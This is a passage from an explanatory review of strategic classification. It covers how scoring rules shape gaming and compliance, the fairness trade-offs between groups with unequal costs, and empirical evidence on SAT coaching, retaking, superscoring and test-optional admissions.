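Here $r$ is the value of the reward, TPR is the share of compliers who receive it, and FPR is the share of non-compliers who receive it. The incentive to comply therefore depends on the gap between the two rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses a similar model, in which only people who would have complied anyway do so when the rates are equal.

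*Classification in Equilibrium*, by Penn and John Patty, gives an example of how badly the aims of accuracy and good behaviour can conflict. The reward is worth 4, and the cost of complying averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores average 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The table compares the most accurate rules of two types with two simple alternatives calculated from the same assumptions.

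| Rule | People who comply | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward nobody | 16% | 84% |
| Reward scores above −0.26 | 91% | 85% |
| Reward scores below −1.55 | 7% | 87% |
| Reward scores above 0.5 | 98% | 69% |

The most accurate rule rewards people with very low scores. Complying makes a low score less likely, so some people who would have complied without any reward no longer do. Almost nobody then complies, and the designer can be right 87 percent of the time by rejecting nearly everybody. Almost all of the few people who get the reward have failed to comply. A designer who wanted as many people as possible to comply would instead reward scores above 0.5, and would have to accept being wrong about nearly a third of them.

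Penn proves that in this model the most accurate rule always has a single cut-off and rewards either the scores above it or the scores below it. For any more complicated rule, some single cut-off gives people the same incentive, and so produces the same behaviour, with no more mistakes. In Penn's own example, rewarding low scores raises accuracy from 78.7 to 80.1 percent and cuts compliance from 81 to 13 percent. In both examples, the designer gains less than two percentage points of accuracy and most people stop behaving well.

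The examples are mainly useful as a warning against making accuracy the goal, since no college is likely to announce that it will admit only its weakest applicants. Accuracy counts the correct rejection of a non-complier as a success, so a designer can do well by discouraging people from complying and then rejecting them. *Classification in Equilibrium* identifies goals that avoid this. The main requirement is that, whatever the designer decides about a person, the designer is at least as happy if that person complied as if they did not. One such goal is to reward people only when their probability of having complied meets a threshold the designer chooses.

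Penn and Patty also add gaming to the model, as an action that takes less effort than complying and raises a person's score without counting as compliance. The best rule may then have two cut-offs. In one example, gaming takes 40 percent as much effort as complying and produces scores almost as high. The best single cut-off leads 35 percent of people to game. A rule that rejects only scores between −0.04 and 1.28 reduces this to 21 percent, because people who do nothing now have a better chance of a reward and less reason to game. Accuracy rises from 61 to 62 percent, while compliance falls from 65 to 63 percent. In another example, the more accurate rule increases gaming from almost nothing to 18 percent. Designers who care only about accuracy may therefore discourage or encourage gaming, depending on which makes people easier to classify.

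Differences between groups make the problem more serious. Penn and Patty warn in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, a summary of a related article, that an algorithm designed for accuracy can encourage good behaviour in some groups and discourage it in others. They propose a standard called aligned incentives, which requires a rule to give people in different groups similar reasons to behave well. Groups that face different costs may still respond differently. If complying costs one group 0.5 on average and another group 1, with everything else the same, a reward for scores above −0.26 would lead 91 percent of the first group to comply but only 64 percent of the second.

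## Who can afford to respond, and who pays?

Groups can differ in how hard it is for them to game a score, as well as in how hard it is to comply with it. Hu and colleagues found that when gaming is easier for one group, a designer who has to use one rule for everybody makes mistakes that favour that group.

### Two groups and one cut-off

Every applicant in their model belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, B. The order of moves is the same as in the game of Hardt and colleagues, and acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. Moving from features $x$ to better features $y$ never costs a member of group B less than it would cost a member of group A:

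$$c_A(y) - c_A(x) \le c_B(y) - c_B(x)$$

This can be true even if both groups pay the same price. A $500 preparation course may use a small part of one family's savings but equal another family's food budget for a month. Hu and colleagues show that their condition covers such differences in how much the same expense affects people. It also covers differences in time, information and how much people value being accepted.

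Return to the college with evenly spread scores, where applicants who start at 0.6 or above are qualified, and suppose that raising a score costs 5 per unit in group A and 10 per unit in group B. Members of group A will then climb up to 0.2 to get in, and members of group B up to 0.1. A cut-off of 0.8 would classify group A perfectly, and 0.7 would do the same for group B. In general, if $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the true bars for being qualified, the perfect cut-offs are

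$$\sigma_A = c_A^{-1}\big(c_A(\tau_A)+1\big), \qquad \sigma_B = c_B^{-1}\big(c_B(\tau_B)+1\big)$$

Each group's cut-off is the highest score that a member exactly at the true bar would find worth reaching. A college that could use both cut-offs would make no mistakes, but few institutions are allowed to set cut-offs by group, especially when the groups differ in a protected attribute.

A single cut-off should lie from 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.68, unqualified people from both groups get in, and raising the cut-off to 0.7 keeps some of them out without excluding anyone qualified. At 0.82, the college rejects qualified people from both groups, and lowering the cut-off to 0.8 lets some of them in without admitting anyone unqualified.

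With a cut-off of 0.75, the college admits applicants from group A who started at 0.55 or above, and applicants from group B who started at 0.65 or above. It therefore accepts unqualified members of group A who started between 0.55 and 0.6, and rejects qualified members of group B who started between 0.6 and 0.65. At 0.7 its only mistakes are acceptances in group A, and at 0.8 its only mistakes are rejections in group B. Hu and colleagues prove that no sensible cut-off rejects a qualified member of group A or accepts an unqualified member of group B.

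They also allow the true bar to be lower for group B, because a test may understate how well prepared that group's members are even before anyone pays for coaching. If the true bar for group B were 0.55, its perfect cut-off would fall to 0.65 and the range of sensible cut-offs would be wider.

If the groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, every cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 gives the wrong decision for 5 percent of applicants. But if group A makes up 70 percent of applicants, a cut-off of 0.7 would wrongly accept 7 percent of all applicants, while 0.8 would wrongly reject only 3 percent. The college would choose 0.8, and all of its mistakes would be wrongful rejections of applicants from the smaller group.

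The way costs change as scores rise can have the same effect. Hu and colleagues consider a case where the groups are equally large, scores are spread evenly, and group A's costs are a fixed fraction of group B's. They show that if each extra point is harder to gain than the one before, the most accurate cut-off is the one that suits group A. Neither group can climb as far at higher scores, so the difference between them shrinks. If each extra point is easier to gain, the most accurate cut-off is the one that suits group B.

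Most rules use several features, so applicants must also choose which to change. If the score is linear and each further gain in a feature takes the same amount of work, they put all their effort into the feature that adds the most points per hour. In Iowa's index, one ACT point and a tenth of a grade point each add 3 points. Suppose students would work up to 60 hours to gain admission. A student with a good tutor might need 10 hours to gain an ACT point and 30 hours to gain a tenth of a grade point. This student would work only on the ACT and could add up to 18 points to the index. A student without a tutor might need 40 hours for the ACT point and the same 30 hours for the grade. This student would work only on grades and could add at most 6 points. The tutored student could therefore reach 245 from a starting score of 227, while the other would need to start from at least 239.

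The designer can narrow this difference by changing the weights. If the index gave half as much weight to the ACT, the tutored student could gain only 9 points, while the other student could still gain 6. But as long as one group can gain more than the other, the mistakes of any sensible linear rule favour that group.

### A subsidy that helps only the designer

Hu and colleagues prove that when group B loses because its costs are higher, paying part of those costs to help it can leave both groups worse off. One such subsidy would be giving poorer applicants vouchers for test preparation.

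In their main example, the groups are the same size and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true bar is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and the costs are

$$c_A(x) = 8\sqrt{x} + x, \qquad c_B(x) = 12\sqrt{x}$$

The designer chooses a cut-off and what share of group B's costs to subsidise, aiming to minimise mistakes plus three quarters of the subsidy's cost.

Without a subsidy, the best cut-off is 0.398. It classifies group B perfectly but accepts unqualified members of group A who started between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, the designer pays about 44 percent of group B's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546. The higher cut-off classifies group A perfectly but rejects qualified members of group B who started between 0.3 and 0.348. The share of applicants misclassified falls from about 6.4 to 2.4 percent, so the designer gains even after paying for the subsidy.

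The table gives the value of the result minus what the applicant pays, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Applicant | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, starting at 0.32 | 0.22 | 0 (rejected) |
| Group B, starting at 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Group B, starting at 0.45 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Group A, starting at 0.35 (unqualified) | 0.64 | 0 (rejected) |
| Group A, starting at 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 |
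| Either group, starting at 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

No applicant gains. Those who start above 0.546 get in either way without having to do anything, and those who start too low are rejected either way. Everyone else who used to get in now has to do more to get in or is rejected.

Before the subsidy, the designer keeps the cut-off low because a higher one would exclude too many qualified members of group B. The subsidy lets these people raise their scores further for the same money. A higher cut-off then excludes fewer of them, so the designer can use one to keep out unqualified members of group A. For the applicant in group B who starts at 0.35, raising the score by a given amount costs 44 percent less, but the cut-off is now about four times as far away.

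The theorem shows only that this can happen. Hu and colleagues give further examples with linear costs to show that the result doesn't depend on unusual cost functions. In one, the designer considers wrongful rejections twice as bad as wrongful acceptances, and classifies group B perfectly with or without the subsidy. The subsidy pays 0.6 percent of group B's costs, and the cut-off rises from 0.55 to 0.552. As in the main example, members of group B who have to move up to reach the cut-off pay more than before, but here the difference is tiny.

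Hu and colleagues say that a conscientious designer can avoid the paradox by classifying people in the same way after introducing the subsidy. Keeping everyone's decision the same is not enough, because in the example with 0.552 every member of group B gets the same decision as before but pays more. The cut-off itself has to stay the same. If it stayed at 0.398 in the main example, nobody in group B would pay more than before and many would pay less.

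With the subsidy, however, members of group B who started as low as 0.232 could afford to reach the cut-off, even though those below 0.3 are unqualified. The designer would make the wrong decision for another 3.4 percent of applicants and would also pay for the subsidy. A designer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to offer a subsidy on these terms. A charity or government could pay instead, but it would need the college to promise not to raise the cut-off.

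In some cases the designer and both groups, on average, would be better off if gaming were impossible. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the true bars are again 0.4 and 0.3, raising a score costs 3 per unit in group A and 4 in group B, and the designer tries to make the same number of mistakes in each group. Removing gaming lowers the cut-off from 0.64 to 0.35 and the share of wrong decisions from about 9 percent to 5 percent. Both groups gain on average because nobody bears the cost of raising a score, although some unqualified members of group A lose their places.

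### What qualified people pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, defined the social burden of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big]$$

where $y=1$ means that a person is qualified. It is the average cost of the cheapest change that would get a qualified person accepted. It includes people who would decide that acceptance isn't worth the cost, so researchers can calculate it without knowing how people respond.

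For the college whose applicants pay 5 or 10 per unit, with equal numbers in each group, the figures are:

| Cut-off | Wrong decisions | Burden on group A | Burden on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 5% | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 5% | 0.141 | 0.281 |
| 0.80 | 5% | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 removes two thirds of the mistakes for a fairly small burden. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 quadruples the burden without improving accuracy. A college that looked only at its mistakes would have no reason to prefer 0.7 over 0.8.

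Milli and colleagues prove that when changing their features is equally hard for everyone, a designer who guards against gaming can't improve accuracy without increasing the social burden. The most accurate cut-off imposes the largest burden of any cut-off worth considering. They recommend that designers weigh accuracy against burden and often choose a cut-off in between. In one of their examples, a disaster relief agency that ignores gaming may run out of supplies, but a very strict rule would place a heavy burden on the people who most need help.

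Counting the burden on qualified applicants also makes retraining look better than it did on accuracy alone. The college that retrained its model every year stopped at 0.70 instead of the error-free 0.80, but at 0.70 that burden is only a quarter of what it is at 0.80.

Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' burdens the social gap. If every change costs group B $\kappa$ times as much as group A, and qualified people in both groups have the same features, then

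$$\text{social gap} = (\kappa - 1) \times \text{burden on group A}$$

Raising the cut-off therefore increases both the burden and the gap. Responding can be harder for some people than for others even when institutions offer everyone the same help. Milli and colleagues cite a study of universities that let new parents stop the tenure clock for a year, which found that the policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested reason was that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done in the extra year.

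A gap can also arise when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. Suppose two good borrowers have credit scores of 60 and 54. If a lender requires 58, the first already qualifies and the second needs 4 more points. If the lender raises the requirement to 64 to guard against gaming, the first needs 4 points and the second needs 10, so the difference in how much they must improve grows from 4 points to 6.

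Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, along with whether each person went at least 90 days overdue on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. These Black borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores more, on average, to meet a stricter requirement, even if gaining a point were equally hard for everyone.

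The data don't include the cost of raising a score, so Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per point and tried several ratios between the groups' costs. They argue that Black borrowers probably face higher costs, because one way to reduce debt is to earn more and Black workers earn less on average. The evidence for unequal starting scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence for unequal costs.

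Two almost identical people can also face very different costs. With a cut-off of 0.8 and a cost of 5 per unit, someone who starts at 0.601 incurs a cost of 0.995 to get in, while someone who starts at 0.599 doesn't try and incurs none. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cut-off causes a jump like this unless it lets everyone in. They suggest drawing the cut-off at random from a range of values, so that people's average costs change gradually with their starting scores, and give a method for finding the most accurate way to do so.

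The jump in cost matters less than it might seem, because the person at 0.601 ends up only 0.005 better off than the person at 0.599. When Zuo and Khalili extend their method to equalise acceptance rates across groups, they give each group its own distribution of cut-offs, the kind of separate treatment that Hu and colleagues assume a designer can't use.

### Fairness when the rule changes behaviour

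Gaming doesn't change how many people in each group are qualified. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty consider rules that do change that number, because people decide whether to comply based on the reward. They re-examine a well-known conflict between two standards of fairness in this setting. Error-rate balance requires that people who behave the same way have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. Predictive parity requires that a favourable decision be equally reliable in each group.

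Suppose half of group A and 16 percent of group B comply, and in each group a rule rewards 80 percent of those who comply and 20 percent of those who don't. The rule has error-rate balance. But it lacks predictive parity, because 80 percent of the people it rewards in group A have complied, compared with 43 percent in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that an imperfect classifier generally can't meet both standards when the groups comply at different rates.

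Their proofs treat those rates as fixed, but a designer who controls the reward can change them. The incentive to comply is again the reward multiplied by the gap between the two acceptance rates, here 0.6. Suppose the cost of complying averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Without a reward, 50 and 16 percent comply, as above. Rewards of 1.67 for group A and 3.33 for group B would raise compliance to 84 percent in both. The rule would then meet both standards, because about 95 percent of the people it rewards in each group would have complied.

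The drawback of this solution is that the same decision is worth twice as much to someone in group B. A college might create such a difference by giving larger scholarships to applicants from one group. Penn and Patty compare it to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income. They prove that a designer who can set different rewards can always meet both statistical standards without discouraging anyone from complying. If the costs of complying are higher throughout one group's distribution, as here, the rewards have to differ.

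If the two cost distributions cross, the same reward can produce equal compliance in both groups, but that compliance may be low. Suppose group A's costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while group B's average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A reward of 3.33 for everyone leads 84 percent of each group to comply. But if group B's costs average −1 instead, the only equal reward that produces equal compliance is negative, which penalises favourable decisions and so discourages people from complying. Compliance then falls from 50 percent in group A and 84 percent in group B to 16 percent in both. The rule would meet both statistical standards and treat the groups alike, even though most people would not comply.

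The theorem shows that a solution exists but doesn't show that it is a good one. The rule that Penn and Patty construct for their proof makes some decisions at random and rewards half of the people who don't comply. They chose it because it is easy to analyse, and they don't recommend using it in practice. The designer also has to know how costs are distributed in each group.

Their solution does not address gaming, which can make fairness requirements backfire. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites work by Estornell and colleagues in which constraints meant to make a rule fairer between groups made it less fair once people changed their features.

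### Which results survive weaker assumptions?

Hu and colleagues assume that the designer knows each group's costs. They say their general findings don't depend on knowing exactly who is qualified, because the designer could estimate this from a sample. Wrong estimates of the costs can do more damage. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that for many types of cost function, even a small error can, in the worst case, make a classifier practically useless. They propose choosing the rule that does best under the least favourable costs the designer considers possible.

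With a single score, the harm is more gradual. A college that misjudged how far people could climb might set a cut-off below 0.7 or above 0.8, and would then make the same kind of mistake in both groups. The division of mistakes between the groups therefore depends on the college knowing how far people can climb. Group A has an advantage at any cut-off, because its members can reach it from 0.2 below and members of group B from only 0.1 below.

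The division of mistakes also depends on everyone in a group having the same costs. If some members of group A have high costs and some in group B have low ones, the college will make both kinds of mistake in both groups. Wrongful acceptances will still be more common in group A and wrongful rejections in group B if low costs are more common in group A and the groups start with similar scores.

Applicants in these models also know the rule exactly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* shows that a designer who assumes this chooses a stricter cut-off, with a higher social burden, than under a wide range of other assumptions about behaviour. Suppose raising a score costs everyone 5 per unit, but 60 percent of applicants never respond. A college that expects everyone to respond sets the cut-off at 0.8 and gets 12 percent of its decisions wrong. At 0.6 it would get 8 percent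 wrong, and qualified applicants would not have to raise their scores.

Lack of information can also widen the inequality between groups. Someone who doesn't know the rule behaves like someone who can't change their features. If nobody in group B knew the rule, its members would get in only if they started at or above the cut-off, while members of group A could still climb 0.2 to reach it.

When people in both groups misunderstand the rule, those who can change their features more easily can lose more. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies people who receive an inaccurate signal of how much each feature counts. Suppose a one-unit increase in a feature is really worth 1, and changing the feature by $d$ units in either direction subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ from a person's gain in group A and $d^2$ in group B.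 People who know the true value raise the feature by 1 unit in group A and half a unit in group B, for net gains of 0.5 and 0.25.

Now suppose half of each group believes a unit is worth 3 and the other half believes it is worth −1. Members of group A move by 3 units or by −1, and have an average net loss of 1.5. Members of group B move half as far and lose only 0.75. Group A's scores still rise more on average, so it keeps its advantage in scores, but its members are now worse off than those of group B because moving is easier for them and they go further on the same mistaken beliefs.

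Avasarala and colleagues find that this harm is limited if people know the signal is unreliable and allow for it. In that case, the difference between the groups is often smallest when people have partial information about the rule. Their model uses a continuous score, so the finding may not apply to a cut-off.

The most important assumption is that changing a feature never improves anyone. If every gain in score were instead a real gain in preparation, the college could set the cut-off at 0.6 and make no mistakes, because everyone who reached it would be qualified. Those who started above 0.6 would not need to raise their scores. A subsidy for group B would help more of its members to qualify, and the college would have no reason to raise the cut-off in response. The division of mistakes, the trade-off between accuracy and burden, and the subsidy paradox would disappear.

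Access would remain unequal, even though an audit of the college's accuracy would find nothing wrong. Among people who started between 0.4 and 0.5, only those in group A would have the means to become qualified.

A scoring rule chosen to produce the most improvement across two groups can still lower the true quality of one of them. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, using a model in which people work out a hidden rule from the results of friends and acquaintances, and the changes they make can affect their true quality. The rule may suit the way one group can improve but lead the other to make harmful changes. They also show that both groups improve if the same changes are similarly difficult for both, or if there is little overlap in what the groups know about the rule.

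## Do SAT-weighted admissions drive test preparation, and does it pay?

Researchers have mostly studied whether the two responses in Hu and colleagues' SAT example, preparation courses and resits, raise scores. They have done much less research on whether admissions rules cause students to take them.

### Who prepares

The newest national figures are more than a decade old. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025), a review of research on test preparation, uses a survey of students due to finish high school in 2013. By spring 2012, 41 percent had taken a preparation course, which could be anything from a class at school to private tutoring. The share of students who had taken a course, the SAT or ACT, or both was 69 percent in the most advantaged fifth of families and just under half in the bottom three fifths. That share was 65 percent for Asian American and Pacific Islander students, 56 percent for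 Black students, 55 percent for white students and 47 percent for Hispanic students.

*Shadow Education, American Style* (Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno, 2010) covers 8,150 students who were in their last year of high school in 1992 and had taken or planned to take the SAT or ACT. It classifies students by the most intensive preparation they used: 27 percent used none, 40 percent only books, videos or software, 15 percent a school course, 11 percent a commercial course and 7 percent a private tutor. Among otherwise similar students, those from richer families were more likely to use the expensive options, commercial courses and tutors, but not clearly more likely to use books or school courses. Black students were more likely than white students from similar backgrounds to take courses and have tutors. Hu and colleagues' point about unequal means therefore fits differences in income better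 than differences in race.

Tutoring from the Princeton Review, a large preparation company, costs between $175 and $364 an hour, according to Brookings. The College Board, which runs the SAT, launched an online course with Khan Academy in 2015 that is free to everyone, but only 10 percent of students in a College Board study practised for six hours or more. ACT, Inc. gave free access to its own online course to a randomly chosen group of students who had expressed interest, and over half never used it. About half of the students who paid for that course never used it either, so price is not the only obstacle.

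Bell and Kim (2025), in *The Effect of College Entrance Exam Policies on Test Preparation*, come closest to testing whether admissions testing causes preparation. They compared the number of tutoring centres in states that began requiring every high school student to take the SAT or ACT, at no charge, with the number in states that never did. The requirement led to about 16 percent more centres. The increase was about 7 percent in the poorest third of counties and 27 percent in the richest third. Music and martial arts schools showed little or no such growth, so a general boom in spending on children is unlikely to explain the increase.

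One possible reason is that better-off students used to gain an advantage just by taking the exam, and once everyone took it, they needed higher scores to keep that advantage. But Bell and Kim counted businesses, so they can't tell which families in a county paid for tutoring. The policy also changed how many students took the exam, while Hu and colleagues' claim is about how much weight colleges give it. A more direct study would measure preparation before and after colleges changed that weight. Many colleges stopped requiring scores in 2020, but the national figures on preparation are too old to show whether preparation then fell.

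### Why a score gain is not a coaching effect

A preparation company can truthfully advertise that its customers gained 80 points and still have taught them very little. The effect of coaching is

$$\text{gain with coaching} - \text{gain the same student would have made without it}$$

Nobody can observe the second gain, so researchers estimate it from students who were not coached.

*The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, by the education researcher Derek Briggs, uses the same national survey as Buchmann and colleagues. The analysis covers 4,730 students who took the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, and later the SAT or ACT. Those who took the SAT had combined maths and verbal scores about 60 points higher than their PSAT results implied. A student who gained 80 points after a course might therefore have gained 60 without it.

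Students who took commercial courses came from richer families than other students, studied more outside school and were more likely to have a tutor for their schoolwork. After controlling only for PSAT scores, Briggs found that coached students scored 33 points higher than uncoached ones. Controlling for family background and school performance as well reduced the difference to 22 points, and adding motivation and other preparation reduced it to 21. Briggs also reports that Powers and Rock, in a large study published in 1999, put the combined effect at between 21 and 34 points.

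Buchmann and colleagues found similar effects. Compared with no preparation, a school course was associated with about 26 extra points, a commercial course with 30 and a private tutor with 37. Books, videos and software had no clear effect. These figures may still overstate the benefit of preparation. Students who prepared were also more likely to attend selective colleges, but their SAT scores explained only about a tenth of this difference, so preparation may partly reflect ambition that the researchers could not measure.

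Random assignment deals with this problem because ambitious students are equally likely to end up in either group. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, found that the median effect in randomised studies was 12 points in maths and 14 in verbal. The courses in these studies averaged about 16 hours, less than half as long as those in other studies, and Educational Testing Service, a testing organisation, sponsored most of these studies. An earlier review by Betsy Jane Becker pooled 70 estimates from randomised and non-randomised studies and found an effect of about 60 points for the two sections combined. In 24 later estimates that Briggs collected, the effect on a single section ranged from −16 to 59 points, with a median of 18.

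Other large figures come from weaker comparisons. Brookings describes a 2017 College Board analysis in which students who spent 20 hours on the free Khan Academy course gained 115 points, including what they would have gained anyway. A 2020 follow-up compared users with non-users and found a difference of 21 points for those who practised for at least six hours, or 39 for the few who also followed one of the recommended study practices. In studies sponsored by ACT, Inc., low-income students who took a live online course from Kaplan, another preparation company, gained one ACT point more than others, equivalent to 20 or 30 SAT points. None of these studies assigned students at random. In ACT, Inc.'s randomised study of its own course, free access made no difference to scores, but so few students used the course that the result is weak evidence about the effect of regular use.

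The most expensive tutoring could be more effective than any of this, but Brookings found no rigorous study of it. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023) looked for indirect signs in the scores of 120,384 students from ninth to twelfth grade. Families have little reason to pay for coaching before the low-stakes early PSATs, but much more before the SAT. If wealthy students routinely bought highly effective coaching, their scores should rise unusually fast between tenth and twelfth grade. The gains were similar to those between ninth and tenth grade. Scores improved more than expected for 3.4 percent of students from advantaged families and 1.1 percent of those from disadvantaged ones. The College Board paid for the study. The method is suited to finding large effects, so many students could still have gained 20 or 30 points from coaching.

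Gains of that size can matter to a student near a threshold. The Iowa applicant with an index of 242 needed ten more SAT points for automatic admission. Buchmann and colleagues cite a survey of 130 institutions in which more than a third agreed that 20 extra points in SAT maths would significantly improve an applicant's chances.

### Retaking the test

Retaking the SAT is cheaper than most coaching and probably raises scores more. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2020) used College Board records of nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Only 54 percent took the SAT more than once. Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students.

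Colleges' rules for counting scores encourage students to retake the SAT. Nearly three quarters of the four-year colleges that used SAT scores said they considered only an applicant's best result, and most of these used the superscore, which combines the best score on each section from any sitting. Suppose a student scores 500 on all three sections, then 540, 480 and 520 on a retake. The total rises from 1500 to 1540, but the superscore is 1560. Luck alone tends to raise a superscore when a student retakes the test, because only the best score on each section counts.

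Students who retake the test may be more ambitious than those who don't, so Goodman and colleagues needed a reason for retaking that had nothing to do with ambition. They found one in round numbers. A student with 1790 is almost identical to one with 1800, but students just below a multiple of 100 were on average 0.9 percentage points more likely to retake the test than those at or just above it. The jump was as large as 12 points at the highest threshold. Its effect on later results gives the effect of retaking:

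$$\text{effect of retaking} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome at the threshold}}{\text{difference in retake rate at the threshold}}$$

If retaking raises a superscore by 88 points, for example, the extra retaking among students just below a threshold will raise their average superscore by only about 0.8 points. Detecting such a small difference takes millions of records. The method also assumes that missing a round number affects college results only through retaking.

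These jumps are evidence of reactivity. Before the SAT had a third section, they appeared at round numbers on the 1600-point scale. After it was added, they largely moved to the new scale. Students were responding to the total they saw, even though the state admission and scholarship cut-offs that Goodman and colleagues could find used only the maths and reading sections.

The second total was 46 points higher than the first on average, and the superscore rose by 88 points, or nearly 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how the gains differed between groups. The college figures include the effect of further retakes, because students who retook the test after missing a round number did so about 1.3 times on average.

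| Students | Rise in superscore after one retake | Rise in chance of attending a four-year college |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 points | 13 percentage points |
| First score in the lower half | about 120 points | 33 percentage points |
| Low-income | 109 points | 30 percentage points |
| Black, Hispanic or Native American | 94 points | 20 percentage points |

Retaking the SAT mainly moved students from two-year colleges, or from no college, to moderately selective four-year colleges. It made little difference to where higher-scoring students went, and enrolment at the colleges with the highest graduation rates did not change.

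Low-income students therefore gained most from retaking but did it least. If they retook the test as often as high-income students, another 20.6 percent of them would retake it, and each of these extra retakers would be 29.9 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college. This would raise low-income test-takers' enrolment rate by about 6 points, a quarter of the 24.9-point gap between them and high-income test-takers. Since many students never take the SAT or ACT, equal retaking would close up to 10 percent of the income gap among all high school graduates, and up to 7 percent of the gap between Black, Hispanic and Native American graduates and others.

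These estimates may be too high. Students who care about missing a round number may be unusually determined to attend a four-year college. Colleges might also raise their standards if many more applicants had higher scores, as the designer does in Hu and colleagues' subsidy example, or high-income students might retake the test even more often.

The fee explains only part of the difference in retaking. Low-income students can take the SAT twice for free, but 53 percent of those who used a fee waiver for their first test did not take a second. Timing is a larger obstacle. Over 40 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took the test in their final year, when few chances to retake remained, compared with just over 20 percent of white and Asian students. "Can you retake the SAT?" was also a common web search, so some students may not know that they can.

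A superscore gain of 88 points is about 29 points per section, compared with 10 to 17 per section for coaching in Powers and Rock's study. The comparison isn't exact, because the gain from retaking includes whatever students learned between sittings, and some may have paid for coaching in that time.

### Does preparation make the SAT a worse predictor?

If preparation inflates advantaged students' scores, those students should do worse at college than disadvantaged students with the same scores. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, tested this with 14,620 students at several of the most selective American colleges. Disadvantaged students did no better than others with the same scores, and in some comparisons did slightly worse. Scores also predicted first-year grades much better than high school grades did.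 On a four-point scale, students with the maximum SAT score averaged 0.43 grade points higher than otherwise similar students who scored 1200.

This is good evidence against a large distortion, but the study could not have detected a small one. In its data, a 100-point higher SAT score was associated with grades about 0.1 points higher. Suppose coaching adds 30 SAT points, and 30 percent of advantaged students and 10 percent of other students get it. Advantaged students' scores would then be inflated by an extra 6 points on average, which corresponds to less than 0.01 grade points. Disadvantaged students may also face difficulties at college, such as needing a job, that lower their grades and hide any inflation in other students' scores. The results may not apply to less selective colleges. Friedman and colleagues cite research at the University of California in which high school grades were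 better predictors than test scores.

Superscores may reduce accuracy more than coaching does. Goodman and colleagues quote a study by Vigdor and Clotfelter, which called superscoring "the costliest, least accurate, and most biased" of the available ways to use repeated scores.

It is less clear whether preparation teaches students anything useful, although Hu and colleagues assume in their model that it does not. Goodman and colleagues could not tell whether second scores were higher because students had learned more or knew the test better. Brookings notes strong evidence that individual tutoring helps students learn academic subjects, and an SAT tutor who explains algebra to someone who missed it at school could do the same. But the students with the most to learn rarely use SAT tutors. Researchers could settle the question by comparing the college grades of coached and uncoached students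 who began with the same score and similar backgrounds, but none of the coaching studies described here did so.

### When students can withhold their scores

When the pandemic closed test centres in 2020, most colleges made scores optional. According to Brookings, the share of colleges on the Common App, a shared application platform, that required scores fell from 55 percent in 2019–20 to 5 percent in 2021–22. Higher Ed Dive reported that about two fifths of the platform's applicants included scores in 2020–21, down from more than three quarters the year before. Some of those who left scores out had been unable to take a test, but many applicants continued to withhold scores after test centres reopened. At a group of colleges that the College Board (2025) studied, the share of applications with scores fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 48 percent in 2024. Whether applicants submitted their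 scores depended mainly on how those scores compared with the ones usual at the college.

Applicants can quickly change a classifier's input by withholding a score. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) examined applications to Dartmouth, where 46 percent of applicants withheld their scores. The average reported score rose from 1421 to 1465. This 44-point rise is larger than most estimates of the gain from coaching, and it required no learning or practice. Withholding scores also hid useful information. Friedman and colleagues found that students admitted without scores got about the same first-year grades as those who had reported scores just under 1300.

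Some Dartmouth applicants withheld scores that would have helped them because they misunderstood how the college evaluates scores. Dartmouth judges a score against the applicant's school and background, so a 1400 from a struggling school may impress admissions officers more than a 1500 from a privileged one. According to Dartmouth's *FAQ*, students with strong scores for their schools often withheld them when the scores fell below the college's typical range.

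About a fifth of the students who applied without scores had already sent their results to Dartmouth, so Sacerdote and colleagues could see them. Among disadvantaged applicants with scores of at least 1420, the college admitted an estimated 10.2 percent of those who reported their scores and 2.9 percent of those who did not. For students with scores from 1450 to 1490 whose parents had been to college, the rates were much closer, at 3.6 and 2.6 percent. Students who withheld good scores may have had weaker applications in other ways, so reporting might not have tripled their chances. But the difference between the groups fits the explanation that Dartmouth already knew how to judge applicants from familiar schools.

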